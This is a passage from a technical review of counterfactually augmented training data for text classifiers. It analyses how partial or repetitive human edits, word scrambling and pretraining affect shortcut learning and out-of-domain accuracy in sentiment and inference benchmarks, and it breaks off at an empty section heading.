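Suppose the shortcut's average in the test data is *k* times its average in training, so that *k* = 1 means it works as well as before, *k* = 0 means it is uninformative and *k* = −1 means it has fully reversed. The seed-trained classifier's ratio of average to spread is then (1 + *k*)/√2. The partial-edit classifier ignores the shortcut, so its ratio stays at √*m*. By this reference's own calculation, partial edits win when

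*m* > (1 + *k*)²/2.

Under full reversal the right-hand side is zero. The seed-trained classifier can only guess, because its causal and spurious evidence cancel, so any editing improves on it. For editing to help, the editors need to reach 12.5% of the causal signal at *k* = −0.5 and 72% at *k* = 0.2.

If the shortcut keeps more than about 41% of its strength in the test data, even a classifier trained on complete edits scores lower than one trained on the seeds. On data just like the seeds, the seed-trained classifier scores 92.1% and the one trained on complete edits 84.1%, because the shortcut is useful there. A poor out-of-domain result can therefore occur because the shortcut carried over, even if the editors missed no important features. With the same training data and classifier, CAD can look good or bad depending on the test set.

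Editing does not always reduce accuracy on the original kind of data, contrary to the linear model's prediction. The support vector machine that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained on film reviews did better on original test reviews after they added the edits to its training data. But this also doubled the amount of data, whereas the linear model assumes unlimited data with or without edits.

### Editing only part of the data

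The cancellation is exact only when half of the training examples are edits. This reference's own extension of the model lets the edits make up any fraction *p*. An unedited feature agrees with the label in the remaining 1 − *p* of the examples and disagrees in *p* of them, so it keeps

1 − 2*p*

of its original covariance with the label. At *p* = 0.1 it keeps 80%, at *p* = 0.25 half and at *p* = 0.5 nothing. The factor is the same for a shortcut and for an unedited causal feature, so diluting the edits with ordinary examples brings both back together.

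The weights on unedited features fall faster than the covariances. With *m* = 0.5, an unedited feature gets only about 52% as much weight per unit of signal as an edited one when a tenth of the data is edited, and about 24% when a quarter is edited. The edited features always agree with the label, so least squares gives less weight to the unedited features, which are less reliable.

In this model, training with a small share of edits gives higher accuracy than using no edits or editing half the data, even though diluting the edits brings back the neglected features and the shortcut together. At *m* = 0.5, accuracy with an uninformative shortcut is 76.0% both with no edits and with half the data edited, and it peaks at 79.3% when about 18% of the examples are edits. The first few edits shift much of the weight onto features that are certainly causal, while the unedited causal features still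 add more accuracy than the shortcut's noise removes.

Fan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by averaging the two classifiers instead of the two kinds of data. They show that a suitable mixture of the seed-trained and edit-trained weights comes closer to the ideal than either does alone. The best mixture multiplies the weights on everything unedited by |*u*|²/(|*u*|² + |*s*|²), which is a third when *m* = 0.5. That is also what the 18% share of edits achieves, so for this purpose mixing the data and mixing the classifiers come to the same thing. (Their training method takes this complementarity as its starting point.)

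In practice nobody knows *m* or the strength of the shortcut, so the 18% can't be used as a rule. The calculation is more useful as a warning about comparing experiments. If edits make up a tenth of the data in one study and half in another, the two studies test very different amounts of neglect, even if the edits are identical.

The factor falls below zero in datasets with enough edits per seed. With two labels, this happens when *p* is above one half, and an unedited feature then becomes associated with the wrong label. With three labels, and edits spread evenly over the two labels that the seed did not have, the factor is 1 − 1.5*p*, which reaches zero when edits are two thirds of the data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's SNLI set has four edits for every seed, so edits make up 80% of the training data and an unedited feature's covariance with the label would be multiplied by −0.2. The IMDb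 set has one edit per review, so its factor is exactly zero.

### Editing different features in different examples

So far, every edit has changed the same causal features. Suppose instead that there are two equally strong causal features and that each edit changes only one of them. Coverage within each example is one half, whether the editors always choose the same feature or alternate between the two.

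If they always choose the same one, this is the partial-edit case with *m* = 0.5, and accuracy with an uninformative shortcut is 76.0%, no better than with no edits. If they alternate, it is about 83.4%, close to the 84.1% that complete edits would give. This is also the report's own calculation. When half the data is edited, a feature keeps a share of its covariance equal to the share of edits that change it. Under alternation, each causal feature therefore keeps half its covariance and the shortcut keeps none, so the classifier can again distinguish the causal features from the shortcut.

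The split between the two need not be even for this to help.

| Share of edits changing each feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 76.0% |
| 90% and 10% | 78.8% |
| 75% and 25% | 81.7% |
| 50% and 50% | 83.4% |

When editors alternate between causal features, the model gives the shortcut a small negative weight. In an edited example, the shortcut and the causal feature the editor skipped both still point to the old label, so the negative weight partly offsets the skipped feature's misleading contribution. This weight lowers accuracy only slightly on test data where the shortcut is noise. It lowers accuracy more where the shortcut works as well as it did in training, and there models trained on alternating edits do barely better than those trained on repetitive ones (76.7% against 76.0%).

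The gap widens with more features. With four equal causal features, like the four claims in the pizza hypothesis, changing the same one every time gives 69.1%, which is worse than not editing, while rotating through all four gives 82.5%. An even rotation never falls below about 81.4%, regardless of the number of features. In this model, low coverage in each example does little harm as long as the edits are diverse across the dataset, which is the strongest theoretical argument for collecting varied edits. The rotation figures depend on plenty of data, however. With twenty features, each keeps only a twentieth of its covariance with the label, and a few thousand examples might not be enough to detect it.

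By the same arithmetic, edits that change a shortcut by mistake preserve its relation to the label. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, analyse this for automatic editing, where a program picks the passage that seems to decide the label and then rewrites it. Their example is a beer review with one sentence praising the smell and one praising the taste. The label concerns smell, and taste is a shortcut because people who like one usually like the other. In the worst case, a share α of the edits reverses the taste sentence by mistake and leaves the smell sentence unchanged. Smell then keeps its relation to the label in a share 1 − α of the data, and taste keeps its relation in a share α. Plyler and Chi use yes-or-no variables and measure information instead of covariance, so the rule isn't limited to normally distributed features.

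They also find that some mistakes are less harmful than they look. If the program mistakenly replaces the taste sentence with one about smell, the result is "This beer smells great. It smells terrible." The text contradicts itself, but one of its two statements about smell matches the new label, and neither supports the false link between taste and the label. By their analysis, such an edit keeps half of the information about smell that the worst-case mistake would destroy.

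### Pairs that change the shortcut instead

Label-flipping edits identify a shortcut by leaving it unchanged, but an edit can also change the shortcut and keep the label. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) provide a theory of this second case in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*. They use pairs of examples that the best possible classifier should treat alike, such as X-rays of one patient from two machines, or a cow in a field and the same cow edited onto a boat. They train a classifier as usual but require it to give both members of a pair the same output.

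The two members of a pair differ only in the shortcut, so a linear classifier that gives them equal outputs must have weights at right angles to that difference. In the ideal case, each pair eliminates one shortcut. Bai and colleagues prove that the error in a new setting is at most the training error plus a term that depends on how diverse the pairs are and how accurately they isolate the shortcuts.

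Label-preserving pairs also need to be diverse. If they miss a shortcut, the classifier keeps using it but doesn't lose any causal features, whereas if label-flipping edits miss a causal feature, the classifier loses that feature. Making label-preserving pairs requires someone to know what is irrelevant, or at least to have two sources of data that differ only in irrelevant ways.

Bai and colleagues also conclude that robustness is probably infeasible without this kind of knowledge. Their example is a chain in which one feature causes the label and the label causes another feature. We can't tell from ordinary data which of the two features is stable. When only some causal features are edited, it is similarly hard to tell whether the unedited ones are stable.

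### Where the model departs from real text

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about features and edits are too idealistic and that they ignore interactions between causal features. This changes how the thresholds should be read, because the linear model assumes that every edit flips the label, however little it changes. If *m* is 0.25, three quarters of the causal evidence in the edited example still supports the old label, and the ideal classifier would agree with the new label only 30.9% of the time. Agreement reaches 50% only at *m* = 0.5, so by the model's own standard, edits with *m* below 0.5 mostly fail to flip the label.

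This makes the pessimistic half of the model hard to apply to film reviews, which readers judge by roughly tallying the evidence. Human readers confirmed that nearly all of the edited reviews had changed sentiment, so the edits must usually have shifted the balance of evidence and are unlikely to have reached only a quarter of it. Editors could still have left many remarks unchanged, provided these were the weaker ones.

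In NLI, editing a single claim can flip the label even though the other three stay true. But a weighted sum of separate claims can't represent a rule that requires all of them to hold, so the thresholds have no clear meaning there, and neither does the 82.5% for rotating through four features. The sign argument still holds, because it assumes only that the unedited claims stay the same while the label changes.

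In the linear model, an editor can also raise or lower a causal feature without adding new words that may become cues. Fan and colleagues address a small part of this problem when they note that the spurious features of a pair may not match exactly, in which case the shortcut regains some weight. The linear model does not represent shortcuts that were absent from the seeds and came in with the edits.

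Finally, least squares starts with no prior knowledge, whereas BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on a great deal of text before being trained on edited pairs. The argument that *u* and *s* are interchangeable applies only to the information in the edited data. A pretrained network may already represent "two" and "three" as incompatible. Training on pairs that change only the verb does little to encourage the use of that knowledge, but it does not necessarily erase it.

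## What happens when the edited words are removed or scrambled

In the linear model, an unedited causal feature and a shortcut look identical in the edited data. To tell them apart, researchers can remove or scramble either the words editors changed or the words they left alone, then see what a classifier can still learn from the rest of the training text. For film reviews, the results are the best evidence that editors miss little of what decides the label.

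### Deleting the edited words

Kaushik and colleagues (2019) took the 1,707 original training reviews, deleted every span an editor had changed, and trained classifiers on the remaining text. They left the test reviews intact. Half of the reviews are positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Classifier | Trained on full reviews | Trained without edited spans |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 80.0% | 57.8% |
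| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| Bi-LSTM (a small neural network) | 79.3% | 60.2% |
| ELMo (pretrained word representations) | 81.9% | 50.3% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 49.2% |

With 488 test reviews, a classifier that guesses could score about four points above or below its expected accuracy by chance. The first three classifiers therefore learned something from the unedited text, while ELMo and BERT learned nothing detectable.

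The signal could come from shortcuts, such as the word "horror", or from opinions that the editor didn't need to change. Kaushik and colleagues lean towards shortcuts. They find it notable that the remaining passages predict the original label even though their meaning is compatible with the opposite one. But a passage can be compatible with a label and still be evidence against it. A complaint about the music, for example, is evidence that a review is negative, but an editor can leave it in a positive review by adding enough praise elsewhere.

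A better argument for their reading is that the test reviews were intact. If a third of editors had left "boring" in place, the classifier would have learned from those reviews that the word is negative, and could have used it in every test review where it appeared. A few such words should have raised accuracy well above 60%, and BERT, being pretrained, should have benefited even more. The low scores therefore suggest that editors rarely left plain words of judgement untouched. The scores are weaker evidence about whether editors left specific complaints, because a small classifier could hardly learn those from 1,707 examples.

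### Scrambling words in film reviews

In the follow-up paper, Kaushik and colleagues replaced words with random ones from the vocabulary instead of deleting them. They scrambled from 0% to 100% of the edited words, in ten-point steps, and separately did the same for the unedited words. They then tested the classifiers on intact text, including Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Each out-of-domain set had equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

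The linear analysis predicts that scrambling the edited words will lower out-of-domain accuracy if those words are causal features. It also predicts that scrambling the unedited words should raise out-of-domain accuracy, at least relative to accuracy on IMDb, if they are shortcuts.

| Training text | IMDb | Edited IMDb | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, intact | 87.8% | 51.8% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 79.9% |
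| SVM, all edited words scrambled | 76.7% | 17.1% | 46.5% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| SVM, half of unedited words scrambled | 82.4% | 63.7% | 76.6% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| SVM, all unedited words scrambled | 78.0% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 66.4% | 81.4% |
| BERT, intact | 87.4% | 82.2% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 83.7% |
| BERT, all edited words scrambled | 69.0% | 31.8% | 56.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| BERT, half of unedited words scrambled | 85.8% | 92.8% | 71.7% | 62.1% | 78.3% |
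| BERT, all unedited words scrambled | 71.3% | 81.0% | 61.8% | 58.7% | 70.1% |

The SVM results fit the prediction well. With the edited words scrambled, the SVM still labels 76.7% of IMDb reviews correctly but is at chance on Yelp. What it learned from the unedited text works on IMDb and almost nowhere else, as expected of a shortcut. It labels only 17.1% of edited reviews correctly because the unedited text is the same in both versions of a review, so a classifier that relies on it tends to give both the old label. This would also happen if the unedited features were causal, so only the out-of-domain scores are evidence of shortcuts.

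Scrambling the unedited words helps the SVM on all three outside sources. On Yelp, it gains 4.2 points when half of them are scrambled and 1.5 when all of them are. The Bi-LSTM also gains about four points on Yelp and three on Amazon when all the unedited words are scrambled, but loses about one point on tweets.

BERT's results don't fit nearly as well. Lightly scrambling the unedited words raises its score by up to three points on Amazon and nearly two on Yelp, but heavy scrambling lowers it by 14 points on both. The heavy scrambling may have removed useful opinions, or BERT may learn badly from a few meaningful words scattered among random ones. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. BERT may also have relied on few shortcuts to begin with, since Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed none for sentiment and found that training against the candidate shortcuts did not help.

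BERT's jump from 82.2% to about 92% on edited reviews probably isn't strong evidence that the unedited text contained shortcuts. The full jump appears when only 10% of the unedited words are scrambled, and nearly the same jump occurs when the noise is applied to words that an automatic method rated as important. Something about the baseline run seems to differ from the others.

The IMDb scores also need caution. The SVM trained on the same 1,707 reviews scores 87.8% in this experiment but 80.0% elsewhere in the same paper. Each of the SVM's IMDb scores in this experiment corresponds to a whole number of reviews out of 245, the size of the validation set, so these scores probably don't come from the 488 test reviews. Deleting words and replacing them with random ones should also affect a word-counting classifier in much the same way, but the SVM scored 57.8% in one experiment and 76.7% in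 the other. BERT's scores showed a similar gap, at 49.2% and 69.0%. The change of test set may explain part of the SVM's gap, but neither paper explains the rest. It is therefore uncertain how much signal the unedited text contains, but that signal clearly doesn't transfer to Yelp.

### Highlighted words, attention and saliency

Kaushik and colleagues repeated the test on an older set of longer IMDb reviews, in which people had highlighted the evidence for the verdict instead of editing it. Scrambling the highlighted words lowered the SVM's Yelp accuracy from 76.2% to 59.3%. Scrambling the other words lowered it almost as much, to 61.6%, whereas scrambling the unedited words in the edited dataset had raised it.

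Longformer, a model built for long documents, fell from 88.6% to 84.7% on Yelp when all the unhighlighted words were scrambled. (The paper's main text reports this as a 3.9-point gain, but its full results show a loss.) Longformer did gain slightly at moderate noise levels, peaking at 89.9%.

These losses might mean that the highlights missed useful evidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) calls it an open question whether human highlights include all the relevant information. But the SVM also fell to exactly 50% on IMDb, which suggests that it had stopped working at the highest noise levels.

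The researchers then tested whether software could find the important words as well as people can. One method picked the words to which a trained Bi-LSTM gave the most attention. The other used saliency, which rates a word by how strongly a small change in its representation would alter the model's output. The table shows how much the SVM's accuracy on Yelp changed when all the words in each group were scrambled.

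| How the words were chosen | Chosen words scrambled | Other words scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Human edits | −28.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Attention | −4.0 points | −5.5 points |
| Saliency | −7.7 points | −1.3 points |

Human editors were clearly better at finding words that matter outside IMDb. Scrambling every word selected by attention left BERT's IMDb accuracy at 90.3%, above the baseline with intact text. When all the words not selected by saliency were scrambled, BERT's accuracy was close to chance on every test set.

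Kaushik and colleagues tentatively propose using the pattern in the first row to test whether a method has found the causal spans. It is a good test of whether a method has found some of them, but not of whether it has found them all. An editor who changes three of a review's five opinions would do better on it than a method that picks out names and punctuation, despite missing two opinions.

### Scrambling words in sentence pairs

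The NLI half of the study tests highlighted words, not edited ones. Kaushik and colleagues used e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that explained each label, and kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words. No neutral pair had that many, so BERT classified pairs as either entailment or contradiction.

Scrambling the highlighted words lowered accuracy by about 20 points on similar SNLI pairs and by 21 to 32 points on four other test sets: the human-edited premises, the human-edited hypotheses and two from MultiNLI. Scrambling the other words lowered it by 6.2 points on SNLI and by 2.3 to 5.5 points elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, because the highlighted words mattered more. But removing the other words brought no real gain in accuracy, unlike in sentiment analysis.

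The comparison is also uneven because, as the researchers point out, these pairs often had many more highlighted words than other words. They ran a second version on pairs where the two counts were within 30% of each other.

| Test set | Intact | Highlighted words scrambled | Other words scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.0% | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| Edited premises | 66.9% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Edited hypotheses | 79.2% | 61.8% | 70.8% |
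| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 74.1% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 76.1% | 54.4% | 61.1% |

In NLI, scrambling the unhighlighted words lowers out-of-domain accuracy by up to 15 points. If those words were mostly shortcuts, accuracy should have stayed the same or improved. The result suggests that much of the unhighlighted text is useful, though the method has two problems.

Replacing words with random ones can make the training labels wrong. If "lady" in the pizza hypothesis becomes "tariff", the hypothesis no longer follows from the premise, but the training label is still entailment. Some of the loss may therefore come from mislabelled examples. This complicates the experiment but fits the partial-coverage argument, because a word whose replacement changes the correct label is not a shortcut.

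The highlights may also give away the label. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) reports that a BERT model reading only the highlighted e-SNLI words was right nearly 100% of the time, and attributes this to probable label leakage. People highlight different kinds of words for different labels, so the choice of words is a clue. When those words are scrambled in the training text, their positions may still reveal the label. The intact test text lacks that clue, which could account for some of the damage from scrambling highlighted words.

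In one method from *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021), a model learns to extract the words a person would highlight, rather than random words, and a second model predicts the label from those words alone. For sentiment, this raised BERT's accuracy from 78.1% to 92.3% on Amazon and from 86.8% to 91.6% on Yelp, but it did not help on tweets. For NLI, it mostly lowered accuracy. For example, ELECTRA, another pretrained model, fell from 86.5% to 77.1% on the familiar genres of MultiNLI.

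They suggest that vocabulary explains this. In the film reviews, people had highlighted 21% of the distinct words at least once, compared with 80% in NLI. Nearly any word can decide the relation between two sentences, depending on the other words. This fits the earlier argument that coverage is lower for NLI, although an imperfect extractor could also have discarded words that people would have highlighted.

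More recent evidence suggests that the value of the remaining text depends partly on the model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) trained four small language models on full texts, then compared their confidence in the correct label on the full text and on the highlighted words alone. Across six datasets, BERT was generally more confident on the full text, while ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, was generally more confident on the highlighted words alone. If the remaining text helps one model and hinders another, a single model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether that text is causal. The confidence comparison also can't separate useful evidence from shortcuts, and the highlighted words often form broken sentences that may confuse a model.

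### What the average can hide

The sentiment results support the claim that, outside IMDb, the unedited text misleads simple classifiers more than it helps them, but they don't rule out causal features in that text. Judging by how much editors changed and how far their edits overlapped, a second editor would have changed about 15 words that the first left alone in a 184-word review. Those words make up about 8% of the review and only a tenth of the unedited text. Scrambling all the unedited text removes them along with about 140 words that neither editor touched.

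A net gain in accuracy can hide a loss of causal signal. In the linear model, if editors reach 60% of the causal signal and the shortcut is useless in the new domain, accuracy rises slightly even though the classifier loses the other 40%.

The results of the opposite manipulation are harder to reconcile with low coverage. Under the same assumptions, a classifier trained only on the *unedited* features should still get about 63% in the new domain, but the SVM got 51.5% on Yelp and less on Amazon. The missed features may have been weaker than assumed, or some shortcuts may have reversed and cancelled them out. The missed features may also have been specific to films. For example, learning to recognise complaints about plots doesn't help a classifier judge restaurant reviews on Yelp. Testing on film reviews from another site would help to show whether the features were specific to films.

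Conversely, a shortcut that still works in the new domain could look causal, because scrambling it could lower accuracy.

### Separating missed opinions from shortcuts

A better experiment would scramble only the words that a second editor changed and the first left alone. A control would scramble the same number of words that neither editor touched, matched for frequency and part of speech. If the first editor missed causal features, scrambling the second editor's words should have a larger effect out of domain than scrambling the control words. The difference should be small if the first editor caught nearly all of those features. The second revisions that Kaushik and colleagues left out of their dataset would supply the necessary edits.

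A small difference would be hard to interpret, because the words both editors changed could make up for the missing ones. It would therefore help to train another classifier on the second editor's extra words alone, with everything else scrambled, and test it on films reviewed elsewhere. Accuracy clearly above chance would be good evidence that the first editor missed causal features. The second editor may have changed some of those words only to keep the review coherent, so someone would need to check them.

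Rewriting would be cleaner than random noise because it would leave readable text for BERT to learn from. Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure, in which a second language model checks that the label still holds, could remove an unedited opinion from a review without changing the overall verdict.

In NLI, removing a claim often changes the label, so a simpler test is to change an unedited claim, record the new label and check whether the classifier predicts it. Joshi and He did roughly this by training on one type of edit and testing on others.

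## Training on one kind of edit and testing on others

Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on edits of one type and tested it on edits of every type. This is the most direct test yet of whether models neglect the features that editors leave alone. If they do, a model should do well on its own edit type (the aligned test set) and worse on the others (the unaligned test sets). But models usually do best on data like their training data, so this gap alone doesn't show that training on edits did harm. For that, the model must also score lower on the unaligned test sets than a model trained on the same amount of unedited data.

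### The SNLI results

Each SNLI training set contained 700 seed examples and 700 edits of a single type. Only word replacements, phrase replacements and insertions were common enough to supply 700 edits. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Joshi and He trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the accuracies. The table shows aligned tests in bold.

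| Training data | Word replacement | Phrase replacement | Insertion | Deletion | Quantifier | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 75.2% | 76.8% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | **79.7%** | 71.5% | 68.6% | 61.8% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | **75.3%** | 76.4% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 70.5% | **79.3%** | 69.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

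The model trained on insertions fits the prediction best. It scores 79.3% on insertions but only 55.0% on negations, where it is 14 points below the model trained on unedited data. The test sets consist of seeds and their edited versions, so a model that gave both versions of every pair the same label could get at most 50%, which is only slightly below the insertion-trained model's score on negations.

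Word replacements also look harmful, scoring three to six points below the baseline on all five unaligned tests. Phrase replacements don't fit the pattern, as they beat the baseline on three of the five unaligned tests and fall slightly short of it on their own test. Joshi and He suggest that this type does well elsewhere because replacing any phrase in a sentence includes much of what the other types do.

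Joshi and He may have widened the gap between aligned and unaligned scores by keeping, for each model, the version that did best on held-out examples of its own edit type. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI. Accuracy on examples similar to the training data levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading examples kept rising until about the tenth. A version chosen for its aligned score may therefore not be the best for unaligned tests.

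### The BoolQ results

On BoolQ, models trained on paired data alone did no better than guessing. Joshi and He therefore used a full-sized training set of 9,427 questions and replaced 683 of them with paired data of one edit type. The 683 appear to include seeds as well as edits, so edited questions made up less than 7% of the training set, compared with half for SNLI.

| Training data | Word replacement | Phrase replacement | Insertion | Quantifier | Negation |
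|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited BoolQ | 65.8% | 69.0% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Word replacements | **77.4%** | 80.8% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 64.3% |
| Phrase replacements | 72.3% | **75.6%** | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.9% |
| Negations | 63.2% | 66.7% | 65.4% | 61.8% | **72.9%** |

Here, training on one edit type usually helps with the others. Models trained on edits beat the baseline in 10 of the 12 unaligned comparisons, often by six points or more. In the other two, the model trained on negation edits scores two to three points below the baseline on word and phrase replacements. Training on word replacements even raises scores on phrase replacements more than training on phrase replacements does.

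These gains probably overstate how well learning transfers between edit types. Khashabi and colleagues had workers make the edits hard for a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ. Joshi and He's baseline is much the same model, so it starts at a disadvantage, and training on a few hundred such questions of any type may remove some of it. The BoolQ results are therefore weak evidence for either transfer or neglect.

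### A different sample of unedited data

The SNLI baseline in the main experiment used a single sample of 1,400 pairs. In an appendix, Joshi and He also averaged the baseline over five samples, and the average was lower than the single-sample result on every test. On quantifiers, for instance, it was 69.1% rather than 74.4%.

The appendix also includes a version with 7,000 examples, of which 10% are edits of one type. The table below shows each model's average lead or deficit across its five unaligned tests.

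| Training data | Original baseline sample | Average of five samples | 7,000 examples, 10% edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacements | −4.7 points | +2.5 points | +0.1 points |
| Phrase replacements | +0.5 points | +3.3 points | +0.7 points |
| Insertions | −6.4 points | −2.2 points | +0.5 points |

With the baseline averaged over five samples, models trained on word or phrase replacements match or beat it on every unaligned test. Only models trained on insertions still do clearly worse, falling short on four of the five tests, by one point on quantifiers and nine on negations. Joshi and He say that most of their trends still hold, and models do still perform best on aligned tests. But for two of the three edit types, there is no longer evidence that training on one type of edit makes a model worse on others.

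The result for word replacements is less settled than the table suggests, because their scores rose at the same time as the baseline fell. For example, the accuracy of models trained on word replacements and tested on insertions went from 68.6% to 74.0%. Joshi and He don't say clearly whether they redrew the edits too, but doing so could hardly explain the rise, since any two samples of 1,400 from the 1,568 word-replacement examples must share at least 88% of their contents. Chance variation between training runs is a likelier cause, since the five original runs had a standard deviation of 5.3 points on that test. Against the averaged baseline, the original word-replacement scores would still be behind on four of the five unaligned tests, by up to three points. With either set of runs, training on phrase replacements does no harm, while training on insertions does.

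The harm mostly disappears in the larger training set. Differences from the baseline on unaligned tests range from −1.5 to +3.0 points, and the insertion-trained model matches the baseline on negations, at 77.3%. Joshi and He attribute this to the many unedited examples keeping the model from overfitting to one edit type. The linear model implies something similar, since a neglected feature keeps 85% of its covariance with the label when edits make up a tenth of a three-label dataset, but only 25% when they make up half. The larger set differs from the smaller one in both total size and share of edits, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters. Most of the benefit disappears too. Training on insertions raised accuracy on the insertion test by 7.6 points over the averaged baseline in the smaller set, but by only 0.9 in the larger one.

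The 55.0% on negations, the study's most striking result, comes from a test of only 80 examples. Its standard error is about five points, and averaging over five training runs doesn't reduce this much because every run uses the same 80 examples. The 14-point deficit is about 11 examples, and the nine-point deficit against the averaged baseline is about seven. The insertion-trained model's deficit on word replacements is smaller, at 7.3 points originally and 4.0 against the averaged baseline, but that test has 406 examples and a standard error of about two points. Together, the two results make it fairly likely that training on insertions alone does some harm, though how much is uncertain.

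### Why insertions generalise worst

If an editor inserts "in the park" into a hypothesis about two children eating, every original claim is unchanged, so the model can't learn from the pair when a number or a verb is wrong. A replacement always changes at least one existing claim. On this reading, insertions have the lowest coverage of the three types and do the most harm, as the neglect hypothesis predicts.

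The insertion-trained model beats both versions of the baseline by four to five points on deletions. This isn't really transfer to a new type, because a deletion pair is an insertion pair with the seed and the edit swapped, so the same contrast between a shorter and a longer hypothesis decides the label in both. The insertion-trained model falls below the baseline on every other unaligned test.

The mix of labels in each edit type could also explain the results. Adding a detail that the premise doesn't mention usually turns an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one, while adding or removing "not" usually switches the label between entailment and contradiction. If the insertion data contains few contradictions, a model trained on it would do badly on negations because it saw few examples of one of the three labels. Joshi and He report the size of each edit type but not its mix of labels, so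 we can't rule this out from their results. A model could also have learned a shortcut, such as that longer hypotheses are neutral, which would lower the same scores even if the model didn't neglect causal features. Giving every edit type the same numbers of each label change would remove the first problem and reduce the second.

### Adding edit types at a fixed size

Real CAD contains many edit types, so the more practical question is whether a mixture works better than a single type. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 SNLI examples, again half seeds and half edits, and measured accuracy on MultiNLI, their out-of-domain test. They started with insertions alone and added the other types one at a time. Accuracy rose with the number of types, and with all six it was higher than for 1,400 unedited pairs.

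The result supports collecting varied edits, but the order in which the edit types were added weakens that support. Insertions were the worst type in the cross-type tests, and every type added after them reduced their share of the data. That alone might have raised accuracy, even if variety had no value. Training on phrase replacements alone might have matched the full mixture. Joshi and He report only one order and don't compare the mixture with the best single type on MultiNLI. Repeating the experiment in several orders would have taken little effort, since the datasets are small and the edits already exist.

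*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for training on varied edits, though for a different task, classifying sexism and hate speech. It distinguishes edits that target the features defining the category from edits that don't depend on the category. Training on only the first kind could give a classifier an unintended bias, and combining both kinds reduced it. These edits vary in what they target, which is closer to coverage of causal features than variety in linguistic form is.

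### More data and better pretraining

Joshi and He also increased the amount of training data. When they trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, CAD beat an equal amount of unedited data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy with CAD levelled off, while accuracy with unedited data kept rising and overtook it. This agrees with *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, which found no advantage for CAD at 8,300 examples.

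Their explanation is that each new unedited example may contain a causal feature that is new to the model, whereas new edits mostly repeat kinds of change already in the data, so early edits would help the model and later ones would add little. The curve is consistent with this, but it would look much the same if CAD were less varied for some other reason.

The out-of-domain test for BoolQ was a set of yes/no questions from MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset. Models trained on CAD and on unedited data did about equally well with around 1,000 examples. With more CAD, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) went down, which surprised Joshi and He. They suspect that the model had overfitted to the few kinds of edit in the data.

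Khashabi and colleagues got a more favourable result with the same source of edits. Performance improved consistently as they added up to three edited versions of each of their 1,000 seed questions. Their tests also included yes/no questions from MultiRC, but only 260 of them. That gives a standard error of about three points, so a small rise or fall could easily be noise. The two experiments also differ in design, because Khashabi and colleagues kept the seeds fixed and added edits to them. Their finding means that edits are better than no additional data, but unedited questions could be better than edits.

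The benefit of CAD may also depend on the model. Joshi and He trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI data and tested both on MultiNLI. BERT's accuracy was 59.7% after training on unedited data and 60.2% after training on CAD, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa's was 73.8% with unedited data and 70.0% with CAD, a loss about three times the variation between runs.

RoBERTa was pretrained on about 160 gigabytes of text, ten times as much as BERT. Joshi and He infer that stronger pretrained models can already learn most of what the edits teach from ordinary SNLI. The comparison shows that RoBERTa did worse when trained on CAD than on an ordinary sample, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and BERT showed no clear benefit from CAD that stronger pretraining could have removed.

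### What pretraining can explain

Tu and colleagues provide the best evidence that pretraining reduces the need for edits. They tested models on HANS, which is designed so that models do badly if they treat shared words as proof of entailment. BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%, about chance, while a pretrained BERT of the same size scored 62.5%. The larger version of RoBERTa scored 77.1%.

The pretrained models needed more than pretraining to handle such cases. MultiNLI contains 727 training examples in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. When Tu and colleagues removed examples like these, starting with those whose premise and hypothesis shared the most words, accuracy on HANS fell sharply, and most pretrained models were close to chance after about 6% of the training data was removed. Removing the same number of random examples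 had no such effect. Pretraining had helped the models learn from a few hundred exceptions among 393,000 examples.

If the same is true of causal features in SNLI, a strong model may need only a few ordinary examples in which the number of people decides the label. Editing would then add little. But a few examples aren't always enough, even for a pretrained model. On PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences with the same words in a different order mean the same thing, the pretrained models all scored below 43%, even though their training data included 247 similar cases. Tu and colleagues think that PAWS requires more examples because its sentences are more complicated.

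This explains why CAD might bring no gain over unedited data, but not why RoBERTa loses nearly four points. A model that could already learn everything from ordinary examples should do equally well with either kind of data, unless CAD also lacks something or leads the model to learn something misleading.

### Fewer seeds

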